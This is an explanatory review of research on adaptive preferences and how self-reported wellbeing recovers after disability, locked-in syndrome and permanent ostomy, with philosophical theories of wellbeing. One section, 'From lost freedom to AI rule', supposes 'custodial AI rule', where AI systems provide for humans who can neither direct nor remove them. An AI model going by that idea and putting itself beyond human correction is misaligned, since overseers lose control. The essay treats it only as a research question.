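# Adaptive preferences and the recovery of self-reported wellbeing after lost freedom

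## The question and the terms it needs

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes in response to a narrowed set of options. Philosophers and economists have argued about such preferences since the 1980s. Psychologists, working mostly apart from them, have found that people who lose much of their freedom through disability or imprisonment often come to report more satisfaction with life than outsiders expect. Both groups face the question of how far a person's contentment is evidence that their life is going well.

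Suppose two people each honestly rate their life 8 out of 10. One runs a small shop and could sell it, move to another city or go back to college. The other lives in a closed institution that feeds her, treats her illnesses and keeps her safe, but she cannot leave or change its rules. Years ago she minded these limits a great deal, but now she does not. Are the two equally well off?

"Well off" here means having wellbeing, not money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that philosophers use the term "wellbeing" for what is ultimately good *for* a person, which is different from what is morally good. The resident's life might go well or badly for her whether the institution treats her justly or wrongs her.

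### How surveys ask about wellbeing

Self-reported wellbeing is what people say about how their life is going or how they feel, usually as a number on a scale. The best-known scale is the Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril. Interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they are on now. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by the answers to this one question. In a typical year, the Gallup World Poll puts it to more than 100,000 people in about 140 countries and territories.

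A closely related question is about life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of their own life rather than their moment-to-moment mood. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, recommends that national statistics offices use this question if they have room for only one. The wording in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". By 2023, close to 90% of member countries were collecting such data, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025).

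The two questions are not quite interchangeable. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, randomly assigned 1,581 British adults to the original ladder or to one of four reworded versions, then asked how they had understood the scale and which level they would like to be on. Of the words people used for the top of the original ladder, 17.3% concerned power or money, and that share fell by more than a third when the researchers removed the ladder image. The average preferred step was 8.4, and fewer than a third of people wanted the 10. So an 8 on the ladder may already be close to where a person wants to be, and a low answer from someone in an institution may partly be a judgement about rank.

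The life satisfaction question seems to be the better summary. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) compared the two questions in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*, using data from about 197,000 people in 22 countries. They correlated each question with eleven other self-ratings, covering happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Life satisfaction had the higher average correlation in every country, though the gap was modest, from 0.03 in Israel to 0.13 in the Philippines.

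Psychologists often prefer several questions to one. The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, has five statements and takes about a minute. It measures "global cognitive judgments" of one's life, according to the University of Illinois' *Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*. One statement, as worded in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*, is "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal". People mark their agreement from 1 to 7, so totals run from 5 to 35. TBIMS's *Satisfaction With Life Scale* classes 20 to 24 as average and 30 or more as very high. The extra questions make scores more stable. Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, cite earlier work in which people's scores on two occasions correlated at about 0.8 for the five-item scale and about 0.6 for single questions.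 At 0.6, a change in one person's answer between two interviews means little, so researchers who want to detect a recovery need to average the answers of many people.

Unlike these instruments, which all have people judge their lives, momentary reports record how people feel. In the most direct method, researchers prompt people at random times of day to record their activity and mood. In a cheaper one, the Day Reconstruction Method, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each. In the OECD's version for time-use diaries, people rate how pleasant or unpleasant each moment was, from −3 to +3.

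A person's verdict on their life can differ from their mood. Kapteyn and his co-authors gave several sets of questions to more than 4,000 members of an American internet panel. The verdict questions all seemed to measure the same thing, while questions about good feelings and bad feelings formed two separate groups. People with higher incomes judged their lives to be better, but income had no consistent relation to how they had felt the day before. Someone who has lost a great deal might therefore report that their life has recovered while their daily mood remains low, or the reverse, and a study that used only one kind of question would miss the difference.

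None of these questions mentions freedom. The World Happiness Report treats freedom to make life choices as one of six factors that help to explain ladder scores, alongside income and healthy life expectancy. The OECD has a separate autonomy item, in which people say how far they agree that "I am able to do things that I really want and value in life". Even that item measures people's sense of freedom rather than their actual freedom, so the resident who has stopped wanting to leave could agree with it wholeheartedly although the door is still locked.

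### Three families of theory

Which of these numbers matters, and whether any of them is enough, depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three types.

Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, valued a pleasure by its duration and its intensity. A Benthamite would therefore give less weight to the two ratings of 8 than to how the shopkeeper and the resident feel from hour to hour, which momentary reports come closest to measuring. On this view, if the two feel equally good over their whole lives, they are equally well off, and the locked door matters only through the feelings it causes. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give people whatever experiences they most valued without their knowing that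 none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things and not just seem to do them. Hedonists can reply that this conviction itself helps people get pleasure, because those who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than those who care about their activities for their own sake.

Desire theories, or preference theories, make wellbeing a matter of getting what one wants. They rose with welfare economics, since economists could infer preferences from choices but could not observe mental states directly. On these theories, the standard for a person's wellbeing changes when her desires change. Once the resident no longer wants to leave, the locked door frustrates no desire of hers. One repair is to ask what she would want if she knew more. Philosophers motivate it with the case of an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age.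 Offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he has no conception of either life and chooses to stay, though he might have been better off outside. This repair helps less than it might seem to, because on the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, satisfying a desire benefits only a person who has it. Freedom that the resident would want if she were better informed, but does not want now, would not benefit her until she came to want it. A life satisfaction score corresponds most closely to desire theories, particularly versions that give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole.

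On objective theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whatever that person feels or wants. Some philosophers add autonomy, meaning living one's own life for oneself in an informed and reflective way. If autonomy is on the list, the shopkeeper is better off, other things being equal, even if the two answers are equally sincere. Critics find this élitist because the theorist tells contented people that they lack something they do not miss. Some defenders retreat to a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit only people who also enjoy or want them, so autonomy would do nothing for a resident who is indifferent to it. Others accept the charge but reply that an élitist theory can still be true. One can also think the resident is worse off than she believes and still hold that nobody may overrule her about her own life.

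### Opportunities, adaptation and preferences

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who both held that contentment can hide deprivation, developed terms that describe what the resident has lost. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as taking part in politics or being nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates the difference with voting. A woman who could easily vote but stays at home has the capability without the functioning. Another woman has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport, so she has neither. The shopkeeper and the resident may share many functionings, since both eat well and sleep safely, but their capabilities differ enormously.

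Hedonic adaptation is the fading of an event's effect on wellbeing over time. For example, a man has adapted if his satisfaction drops when he divorces but returns to its earlier level within a few years. Psychologists once thought people almost always returned to a personal set point, but the evidence is now more mixed. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites full adaptation to some large shocks and lasting change after others, including unemployment. Research cited in *Moderators of wellbeing interventions* suggests that people get used to good changes faster than to bad ones, so the effect of losing freedom may not simply wear off.

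Adaptive preferences concern what people want, whereas hedonic adaptation concerns how they feel. The standard example of an adaptive preference is the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The two processes can occur separately. One prisoner may feel fairly cheerful by the third year but still want to get out as badly as on the first day, while another may stop wanting to leave but remain miserable.

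Scholars dispute whether adaptive preferences are defective, and part of the dispute is over definitions. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, contrasts the political theorist Jon Elster, who used the term only for a psychological process, with Nussbaum and the philosopher Serene Khader, who both include a standard of what is good for people in their definitions. The neutral definition, a preference formed or changed in response to narrowed options, leaves open whether such a preference is defective. Robeyns also considers how common adaptive preferences are. In British data that Tania Burchardt analysed, sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education chose differently depending on how deprived they had been, as would be expected if preferences adapt. David Clark, reviewing research on poor countries, found only limited support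 for the idea. Outsiders can easily mistake a sensible response to bad options for damaged preferences.

### From lost freedom to AI rule

Custodial AI rule is a hypothetical situation in which AI systems keep humans safe and provided for, but humans can neither direct nor remove them. Nobody has lived under it, so the evidence has to come from other losses of freedom.

Most of that evidence comes from disability and imprisonment, and neither closely resembles custodial AI rule. A spinal injury takes away movement but may not affect a person's legal rights. A prison sentence takes away liberty, brings stigma and usually ends. Custodial AI rule might leave daily life comfortable and remove only people's control over whoever governs them. Everyone would lose that control at once, so there would be no free neighbours for comparison. People born under it would be in the position of the orphan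 monk. Still, any forecast about whether people would be content under an AI has to start from the human cases, because they show how far contentment can return after people lose options.

The comparison between the two 8s mixes three questions that need different kinds of evidence. One is whether reports recover at all. To answer it, researchers need to survey the same people before and after the loss, then calculate the adaptation share, which is the part of the initial fall in reported wellbeing that people later regain.

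If reports do recover, it remains open whether people are really doing better. The resident's days may have improved. She may also have started to use the scale differently, so that her 8 now means what she would once have called a 5, or she may be telling the staff what they like to hear. This is still a question of fact, but it is harder to answer because most of the evidence is more answers from the same people.

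The remaining question is whether faring well in that sense amounts to being well off. If the resident feels good, wants nothing she lacks and reports all this accurately, a hedonist will call her well off. Most desire theorists will agree, perhaps with some unease about how she came by her desires. An objective theorist who counts autonomy as part of wellbeing will say that something important is missing from her life. Survey data cannot settle that disagreement, but they can show how often it arises. If contentment returns only in part, or only in the reported scores, then people who have lost their freedom and are no worse off by their own standards are rarer than matching scores of 8 suggest.

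## Studies that follow people before and after a disability

In the most famous study of happiness after a disabling accident, from 1978, the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 22 controls who had won nothing, and 29 people whom accidents had left paraplegic or quadriplegic. They did not survey anyone beforehand. Everyone rated their present happiness from 0 to 5, and the winners averaged 4.00, the controls 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96.

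The accident victims were less happy than the controls, and the difference was statistically significant. Many writers have since cited the paper as proof that paralysed people are as happy as anyone else, but the economists Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) note in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that the paper contains no such result. Readers were struck mainly by how small the gap was, since the victims' average of 2.96 is still above the middle of the scale.

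The study also could not show how much happiness the accident victims lost or regained, because it did not measure their happiness before the accident or just after it. The victims did rate how happy they had been before the accident, averaging 4.41, against 3.32 for the controls' ratings of their own past. But they gave those ratings after the accident, when ordinary life may well have looked better in memory than it had felt at the time.

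The paper nevertheless became a main support for set-point theory. Theorists disagree about why people would return to a set point after both good and bad events. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker compared this return to the way the eye adjusts to a change in light. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert thought that people stop reacting to an event once they have explained it to themselves, which is a slower and less automatic process. On either account, people should eventually regain all the wellbeing they lost. Standard economic models, by contrast, did not include adaptation.

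### Comparing people with their own earlier answers

A panel survey interviews the same people every year, so when some of them become disabled, researchers can compare their answers from before and after. The two most important panels here are the German Socio-Economic Panel, which began in 1984, and the British Household Panel Survey, which began in 1991 and covered more than 10,000 adults.

The answers people gave before becoming disabled matter because disability does not occur at random. In the British data, people who went on to become disabled averaged about 4.8 for life satisfaction in the two years beforehand, on a scale from 1 to 7, while people who never reported a disability averaged about 5.3. A researcher who compared disabled and non-disabled people only once would therefore attribute to disability a half-point gap that existed before it.

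Researchers usually deal with this by estimating a fixed-effects equation. A simple one is

Sᵢₜ = aᵢ + cₜ + b·Xᵢₜ + dₖ + eᵢₜ

where Sᵢₜ is the satisfaction that person *i* reports in year *t*. The term aᵢ is a constant for that person, and it absorbs everything about them that stays the same, including a cheerful temperament or a habit of giving high answers. The term cₜ covers whatever affected everybody that year, Xᵢₜ stands for changing circumstances such as marriage, and eᵢₜ is the error. The term of interest is dₖ, the effect of having become disabled *k* years ago. Because aᵢ takes up the stable differences between people, dₖ reflects how far people have moved from their own earlier level.

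The adaptation share is 1 − dₖ/d₀. Suppose a woman's satisfaction drops from 5.0 to 4.0 when she becomes disabled and has risen to 4.4 three years later. Then d₀ is −1.0, d₃ is −0.6, and the adaptation share is 40%.

The share depends heavily on the starting point. If the same woman was at 5.4 before a slow illness began to wear her down, she fell 1.4 points in all and has regained only 29% of that. The share also does not measure the size of the loss, and it is unreliable when the initial fall is small, because a slight error in either number can then change it a lot.

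### Two answers from the same surveys

The psychologist Richard Lucas tested set-point theory this way in 2007. In the German panel he found 679 people who had acquired a long-term disability, with an average of 7.2 years of answers before the disability and 7.4 years after. The British panel supplied another 272, with 3.5 years before and 5.3 after. Their reported wellbeing fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, where one standard deviation of life satisfaction in the British panel is about 1.3 points. They recovered little of this loss in the following years, whereas people who married returned to their old level within a couple of years. Lucas concluded, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*, that "adaptation is not inevitable". Ta (2019) reports in *Adaptation To Disability* that a later team repeated the analysis on a Swiss panel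 with similar results.

Oswald and Powdthavee independently analysed the same two surveys and came to a different conclusion. In the British data, they studied people who gave "long-term sick or disabled" as their employment status, so everyone in the group was out of work. They classed people as moderately disabled if they could still do housework, climb stairs, dress themselves and walk for ten minutes, and as severely disabled if they were unable to do one or more of these things.

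Their raw data include 61 people who became disabled and were still disabled two years later. Their average satisfaction fell from about 4.8 to 3.7 and then rose to 4.1, an adaptation share of a little over a third. With so few people, though, the rise was not statistically distinguishable from no change.

For firmer estimates they turned to the whole panel. Instead of a term for each year since onset, their equation has one term for being disabled now, one for the fraction of the past three years spent disabled, and one for the two combined. For moderate disability the fixed-effects estimates were −0.407, −0.055 and +0.266. The immediate effect is the first number alone. The effect on someone who has been disabled throughout is the sum of all three, −0.196, so about half the initial fall has gone. They ran the same equation in other ways as well:

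| Model and group | Effect at onset | Effect after three years | Adaptation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects, moderate disability | −0.63 | −0.77 | none |
| Random effects, severe disability | −0.96 | −1.06 | none |
| Fixed effects, moderate disability | −0.41 | −0.20 | 52% |
| Fixed effects, severe disability | −0.60 | −0.41 | 32% |
| Fixed effects, moderate, people present in every round | −0.35 | −0.04 | 90% |
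| Fixed effects, severe, people present in every round | −0.64 | −0.23 | 64% |

The headline estimate of 30% to 50% comes from the third and fourth rows. It is rough because the estimate for moderate disability in particular has a wide margin of error.

Oswald and Powdthavee also use the table to explain why their results differ from Lucas's. A random-effects model gives each person a constant too, but it assumes that these constants are unrelated to who is disabled. If people with long histories of disability were less satisfied to begin with, some of that difference will appear in the model's estimates as a lasting effect of disability. This seems to happen in the British data. Having been disabled for all of the previous three years is associated with a loss of 0.66 points in the random-effects model but only 0.06 in the fixed-effects model. Lucas used multilevel models, which are closer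 to random effects.

This can't be the whole explanation. Oswald and Powdthavee also tried a multilevel model on 248 people in the German panel who had clean data from before and after onset, and still found some recovery. They wrote that they could not resolve all the differences.

The results probably differ partly because the studies counted different people as disabled. According to Ta, Lucas kept only people who stayed disabled for at least three years after onset. Oswald and Powdthavee also included people who moved in and out of disability, so their estimates of the initial fall and the later effect come partly from different people. Severity matters too, since their figures show that severely disabled people regained less wellbeing, and a sample chosen because the disability lasted is likely to contain more serious cases.

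### What later panels found

*The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being* (Jones, Mavromaras and colleagues, 2018) is a good test of the statistical explanation because it applies fixed effects to data from a new country. The data come from thirteen annual rounds of an Australian household panel, from 2001 to 2013, with about 12,600 people of working age. People counted as disabled if a long-term condition both restricted their everyday activities and limited the work they could do.

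The Australians who became disabled and stayed disabled for as long as the survey followed them showed no recovery. They should have shown some if the choice of model were what mattered. Their life satisfaction dropped by about 0.9 points on a 0-to-10 scale and was still about that far down ten years later, although the estimates for the latest years may be based on as few as 50 people.

The picture changed when Jones and colleagues sorted 2,191 people by what happened after their disability began. About 30% reported it only once. They were less satisfied that year and back to normal afterwards, but this is not adaptation, since the disability itself had gone. Another 18% had a lasting disability that was not severe, and for them too the fall was clear only in the first year. The 23% whose disability was both lasting and severe lost about 0.6 points, and the loss showed no sign of shrinking.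 (The rest had disabilities that came back once or twice.)

So the Australian average combines one group that recovered almost completely with another that hardly recovered at all. The comparison is a little circular, because "severe" means that people rated their own condition as greatly limiting their work in the years after it began. Someone who has coped well may give a lower rating for that reason and so fall into the milder group. Still, Oswald and Powdthavee found the same ordering by severity, as did Powdthavee in a 2009 study that also used the British panel. In that study, satisfaction with most areas of life recovered within about three years of a mild disability but often remained low four years after a severe one.

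British researchers have since moved to the UK Household Longitudinal Study, a larger survey that replaced the old panel, and they also disagree with each other. Ta used the rounds from 2009 to 2018 and a much broader definition of disability: any long-standing physical or mental impairment or illness. This definition yields almost ten times as many disabled person-years as the employment question would. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction was 0.10 points lower in the year of onset and 0.09 points lower after three or more years, and the difference between these two figures is too small to distinguish from zero. For conditions that limited people through their mental health, satisfaction was about 0.28 points lower at onset and did not recover either.

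Ta then narrowed the analysis to people whose satisfaction had dropped when they became disabled, reasoning that only they had a loss to recover from. They regained between 24% and 84% of the loss, depending on the type of disability and on which earlier years Ta used for comparison. These figures are probably too high, because answers to a single satisfaction question are so unstable that people selected for a low answer in one year will tend to give a higher one later whether or not they have adapted. The result for the full sample is more reliable, but satisfaction initially fell so little in that sample that the result provides little evidence about serious disability.

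*Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (Stockel, 2023) used the same survey to follow 9,543 people who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Life satisfaction and people's ratings of their own health both fell sharply at first. Both then recovered somewhat, life satisfaction more than health, and the pattern varied considerably with severity and between demographic groups. Unlike Ta, Stockel does not assume that a step from 3 to 4 means as much as a step from 6 to 7.

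That difference may not matter much, since de Hond, Bakx and Versteegh (2018) tried both kinds of model in *Can time heal all wounds?* and found the same pattern with each. They studied 5,341 people, with an average age of 72, from a survey of older adults in Europe and Israel. All had a chronic illness and had begun to need help or have difficulty with everyday tasks such as shopping, cooking or managing money. In the first two years of these limitations, people were about 6 percentage points less likely to rate their satisfaction above 7 out of 10 than they had been before. But those who had lived with the limitations for more than five and a half years were about 11 points more likely to give such a rating than people in the first two years, which put them above their level before the limitations began.

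An adaptation share above 100% is somewhat suspect. The estimate holds the number of limitations constant, but many people in their seventies acquire more each year, and each additional limitation lowered satisfaction. The model also has no term for the survey year, so if older Europeans were becoming more satisfied for unrelated reasons, the researchers would have counted this as recovery.

Their other, more informative result is that ratings of health fell sharply when the limitations began and did not recover at all over the same years. People still recognised that they were ill, even while describing their lives as good. De Hond and colleagues suggest that when people judge their whole lives, they can take more account of other things, such as support from friends and family. They could not tell how much of the rise in people's ratings of their lives was real improvement and how much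 came from using the scale differently.

Together, the panels support Lucas's argument that full recovery is not routine, but they show that permanent loss is not routine either. People with milder lasting disabilities often regain most of the wellbeing they lost within a few years. For severe and lasting disability, estimates of the share regained range from almost nothing to about a third, or nearly two thirds among the British respondents who took part in every survey round.

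### Differences between people

Even people with similar disabilities vary widely in how well their satisfaction recovers, and some of this variation is related to personality differences that existed before the disability. Boyce and Wood (2011), in *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation*, had personality measures for 11,680 people, of whom 307 became disabled over the next four years. Agreeableness, the tendency to be warm, trusting and cooperative, was the trait that made a difference. Moderately agreeable people recovered faster and more fully than moderately disagreeable ones, and after four years of disability they were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied.

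Agreeable people may find it easier to accept help or keep their friends, in which case their lives really do go better. They may also be less inclined to complain, to an interviewer or to themselves. Two people who have lost the same options can therefore report quite different levels of satisfaction because their personalities differed beforehand, so a satisfaction score is a poor measure of how much each has lost.

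### Lost freedom and the losses that come with it

A disability takes away options, but it usually brings other harms too. Jones and colleagues asked about eight areas of life separately, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction with health fell furthest, by 2.5 points. Satisfaction with employment opportunities was 2.0 points lower after five years, and people also felt less safe and less a part of their local community. Only satisfaction with the amount of free time rose, by 1.2 points, presumably because many people had stopped working. The chance of having a job fell by 34 percentage points in the year of onset.

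Researchers can remove some of this statistically. Oswald and Powdthavee held household income constant, but the Australian team did not, so the fall it found includes any effect of being poorer. None of these surveys separates the loss of freedom from pain or from how other people treat someone who is visibly disabled. When satisfaction stays low for ten years, the reason may be that people still mind what they can no longer do, that they are in constant pain, or that their condition is getting worse.

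A recovery in reported wellbeing is just as ambiguous. Oswald and Powdthavee mention a blind person who learns Braille and then reports being happier. She has regained the option of reading rather than got used to being without it. In panel data that record only whether someone is still disabled, she and someone who has stopped caring about books both appear to have adapted. Only the second person is relevant evidence on whether people can be content without freedom, and nobody knows how much of the measured recovery comes from people who have stopped caring about what they lost.

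The Australians whose disability ended became much more satisfied with their health, their finances and their prospects of work, yet their overall life satisfaction did not measurably rise. Jones and colleagues suggest that a period of disability may leave a scar. If so, giving people back what they have lost would not necessarily restore their contentment, at least for some years. However, the survey had not seen most of these people become disabled, so the results for becoming disabled and for recovering come from mostly different people.

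People also leave panels. If the unhappiest respondents die, go into hospital or stop answering, average satisfaction among the rest will rise even if nobody has adapted. Fixed effects reduce this problem by comparing each person only with themselves, but they do not remove it, because the later data still come only from those who remained. Oswald and Powdthavee found that neither becoming disabled nor being dissatisfied made people significantly more likely to drop out the following year. Still, restricting the sample to people who had taken part in every round raised the estimated recovery in Britain and lowered it in Germany.

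Household surveys are weakest on sudden and extreme losses because these are rare. In the British panel, only ten people became disabled through an accident and were still disabled two years later. Their satisfaction fell by almost 2 points and then regained slightly more than half of that, but the group was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the rise. To study far rarer conditions, such as locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but almost completely paralysed, researchers have to find patients and ask them directly, usually without any record of their wellbeing beforehand.

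## What patients with severe or permanent losses report and choose

Severely disabled people often say their lives are much better than outsiders expect. This is usually called the disability paradox, after the title of a 1999 paper by Albrecht and Devlieger. They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent.

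That is only a small majority, and Albrecht and Devlieger were more interested in the reasons behind the ratings. For both those doing well and those doing badly, quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relations with the people around them. On this account, someone who restores the balance can live well with an impairment that has not improved.

Some critics deny that there is a paradox. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites one, Koch, who suggested that social support, money, personal outlook or ways of coping could explain the good ratings. A figure like 54.3% is surprising only if outsiders were right to expect misery, and often they are not. Disabled people in the British household panel were less satisfied on average than everyone else, even before their disability began, so the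 paradox does not imply equal satisfaction.

### Locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome is about as severe a loss of physical freedom as a conscious person can survive. It usually follows a brainstem stroke. People can still think clearly, but in the classic form they can move only their eyes, and they communicate by blinking or looking up and down.

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome. Ninety-one replied, and the analysis covers the 65 who gave all the answers the researchers needed. All 65 had been locked in for more than a year, with a median of eight years. Just over half had regained some speech and 70% some movement in their limbs, so many were less paralysed than the term "locked-in" suggests.

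Patients rated their lives on a scale from −5 to +5, where −5 was the worst period they remembered ever going through and +5 was the best period they remembered from before the syndrome. Bruno and colleagues chose this scale because patients who answer ordinary questions may compare themselves with other patients, or mean only that they are fine given their condition. But memory can also bias the ratings in either direction. If patients remember their old lives as better than they were, as Brickman's accident victims may have done, their present ratings will be too low. For some patients, though, the worst period may have been the first months of being locked in, which would make the bottom of their scale lower than a healthy person's and almost any later state look good by comparison.

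Forty-seven of the 65 patients gave a rating of 0 or more, which the researchers counted as happy, and the other 18 gave a negative rating. Zero is a generous threshold, since it is only halfway between a person's worst and best times, but most ratings were not close to it. The median was +3 in the happy group and −4 in the unhappy group, so few patients would have a rating near the average for all 65.

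Other answers make the happy majority harder to interpret. Most patients (82%) were comfortable with their personal relationships, and only 12% were dissatisfied with their recreation. Yet only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important. The patients themselves judged what was important, so this shortfall does not depend on an outsider's idea of a good life.

The researchers also asked whether patients would want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Only half of the happy group and 14% of the unhappy group said yes. Bruno and colleagues admit that this complicates the happy patients' reports. It doesn't show that those reports were false, since some patients may have refused because they feared further brain damage or worried about burdening their families. The study also had no healthy comparison group to show how many people of the same age would refuse.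 Only four of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia, which was illegal in France, said they wanted it.

How far the results apply to other locked-in patients depends on how happy the people missing from the analysis were. The share of the 168 who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone outside the analysis was unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure is probably below the published 72%. The people who replied but skipped the wellbeing questions had more pain and less education than the rest. Undark's *Locked-in Syndrome and the Misplaced Presumption of Misery* includes a similar point from the historian Fernando Vidal about those who never replied, and adds that members of such associations tend to get unusually good care. Many patients also needed a helper to answer, which may have made them more reluctant to complain.

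The sample also excludes patients who had already died. Patients who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. They may have adapted, or the unhappy ones may have died sooner, from complications or because someone decided to stop treatment.

Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed members of the same association for six years, so their sample probably overlaps with the earlier study's. They sent out 197 questionnaires in 2007 and got 67 back. They wrote to those 67 people again in 2013, and 39 replied, but only 30 had rated their lives both times. Of these, eleven had gone up on the same −5 to +5 scale, ten had stayed level and nine had gone down, with no significant change overall.

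Contentment in these patients therefore lasted. The study does not show wellbeing recovering, though, because the patients had already been locked in for a median of about seven years when it began. Rousseau and colleagues recorded only two deaths in the six years, so differences in survival probably explain little of the link between happiness and time spent locked in among stable patients. Survival could matter much more soon after onset. The researchers cite an estimate that 87% of patients whose syndrome has a vascular cause, such as a stroke, die within four months.

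Wishes about resuscitation were less stable than the ratings. Of 23 people who wanted resuscitation in 2007, 15 still did in 2013. The one person in the follow-up who had wanted euthanasia no longer did.

Most other studies also find that locked-in patients report reasonable wellbeing. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) reviewed thirteen of them in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, and most found scores close to those of healthy people or to the questionnaire's reference score. Results for depression were mixed, partly because one common questionnaire can count the effects of paralysis as symptoms of depression. Only two of the four studies that examined time since onset found that patients who had been locked in for longer were doing better.

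### Whether to wait before an assisted death

Bruno and colleagues concluded from their survey that doctors should tell newly locked-in patients they have a good chance of becoming happy again, and should propose a waiting period before acting on any request to die. Where assisted death is legal, the law usually requires suffering that is both unbearable and irreversible. The researchers argued that nobody can call a patient's suffering irreversible until the patient's wellbeing has settled, which may take a year.

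BioEdge's *Most locked-in patients are happy, study finds* quotes an objection that the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu made in a letter to the journal. He thought that doctors should let a competent patient die if the patient knows about this research and the possibility of adapting, and still does not want to wait. He called keeping such a patient alive "hard paternalism", meaning that it overrides an informed choice rather than correcting a mistaken one.

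Both sides want the patient to have the same information, but they disagree about how much authority the patient's present judgement has. The best argument for waiting is that a newly paralysed person has to guess what later years will feel like, often while depressed. Steven Laureys, the neurologist who worked on the survey with Bruno, told Undark that this is a poor time for such decisions. But more than a quarter of the patients in the survey were unhappy, and nobody can tell a new patient which group they will join. A patient might also accept the forecast that they will adapt and still not want to become someone who is content with that life. More evidence about adaptation would not answer that objection.

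The survey also gives little support for any particular length of wait. Everyone in it had been locked in for at least a year, so it offers no direct evidence of how people change in the first year. If the link with time reflects adaptation, some patients need much longer. A year's wait would not have resolved the case of Tony Nicklinson, a British man who had a stroke in 2005. Daily Maverick (2012) reported that he first expressed a wish to die two years after the stroke and was still seeking permission from the High Court at seven years.

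### When there is no way back

Locked-in patients rarely recover, which may make contentment easier, because people who expect to get their old lives back have less reason to accept their new ones. Researchers tested this idea among patients with a colostomy, an opening that surgeons make in the abdomen so that waste leaves the bowel into a bag. Some colostomies are permanent, while surgeons can later reverse others and restore normal function. Which kind a patient gets depends mostly on anatomy, not on personality or choice.

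*Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) studied patients at the University of Michigan's medical center who had just had an ostomy, either a colostomy or the equivalent operation on the small intestine, an ileostomy. The patients filled in questionnaires one week, one month and six months after leaving the hospital. These included the Cantril ladder and four of the five statements from the Satisfaction With Life Scale. The researchers dropped the fifth, about whether people would change anything if they could live their life over, because it would mean something different to someone who had just had this operation.

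| Measure | Type of ostomy | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder (0–10) | Permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Ladder (0–10) | Reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7) | Permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7) | Reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |

The reversible group, which had the better prognosis, started slightly higher than the permanent group and finished well below it. On both measures, the permanent group's rise was statistically significant, as was the difference between the two groups' trends. The reversible group's fall was not significant, so it is safer to conclude that these patients failed to adapt than that they got worse. Symptoms such as leaking bags do not explain the difference between the groups, since both had about the same trouble with them.

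Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why hope might hinder adjustment. Accepting a loss hurts, and people may put it off while they might not have to. They may not want to make the effort to adjust to circumstances they expect to end soon. An uncertain situation is also harder to make sense of, and a patient who keeps thinking about life after the reversal is constantly reminded of what is wrong now. The study did not test these explanations against each other.

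The study was small, starting with 71 patients, 30 with permanent ostomies and 41 with reversible ones. Some died, became too ill or withdrew, and the researchers discarded scores from anyone whose ostomy had already been reversed. By the end they had complete results for 33 people, 19 with permanent ostomies and 14 with reversible ones. The pattern was the same among those 33 alone. The ladder score rose from 5.32 to 6.89 in the permanent group and fell from 5.50 to 5.29 in the reversible group.

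That check accounts for the patients who dropped out, but not for how reversals changed the comparison. By six months, 13 patients had reported that their ostomy was gone. Those who remained in the reversible group were still waiting, some perhaps because of complications or delays, so their low scores could reflect disappointment more than hope. Cancer may also have affected the comparison, since it was a reason for the operation for 18 of the 30 permanent patients but only 7 of the 41 reversible ones. Someone who has just had a tumour removed has a separate reason to feel better over the next six months. The researchers adjusted for the cause of the operation, but such an adjustment is rough in groups this small.

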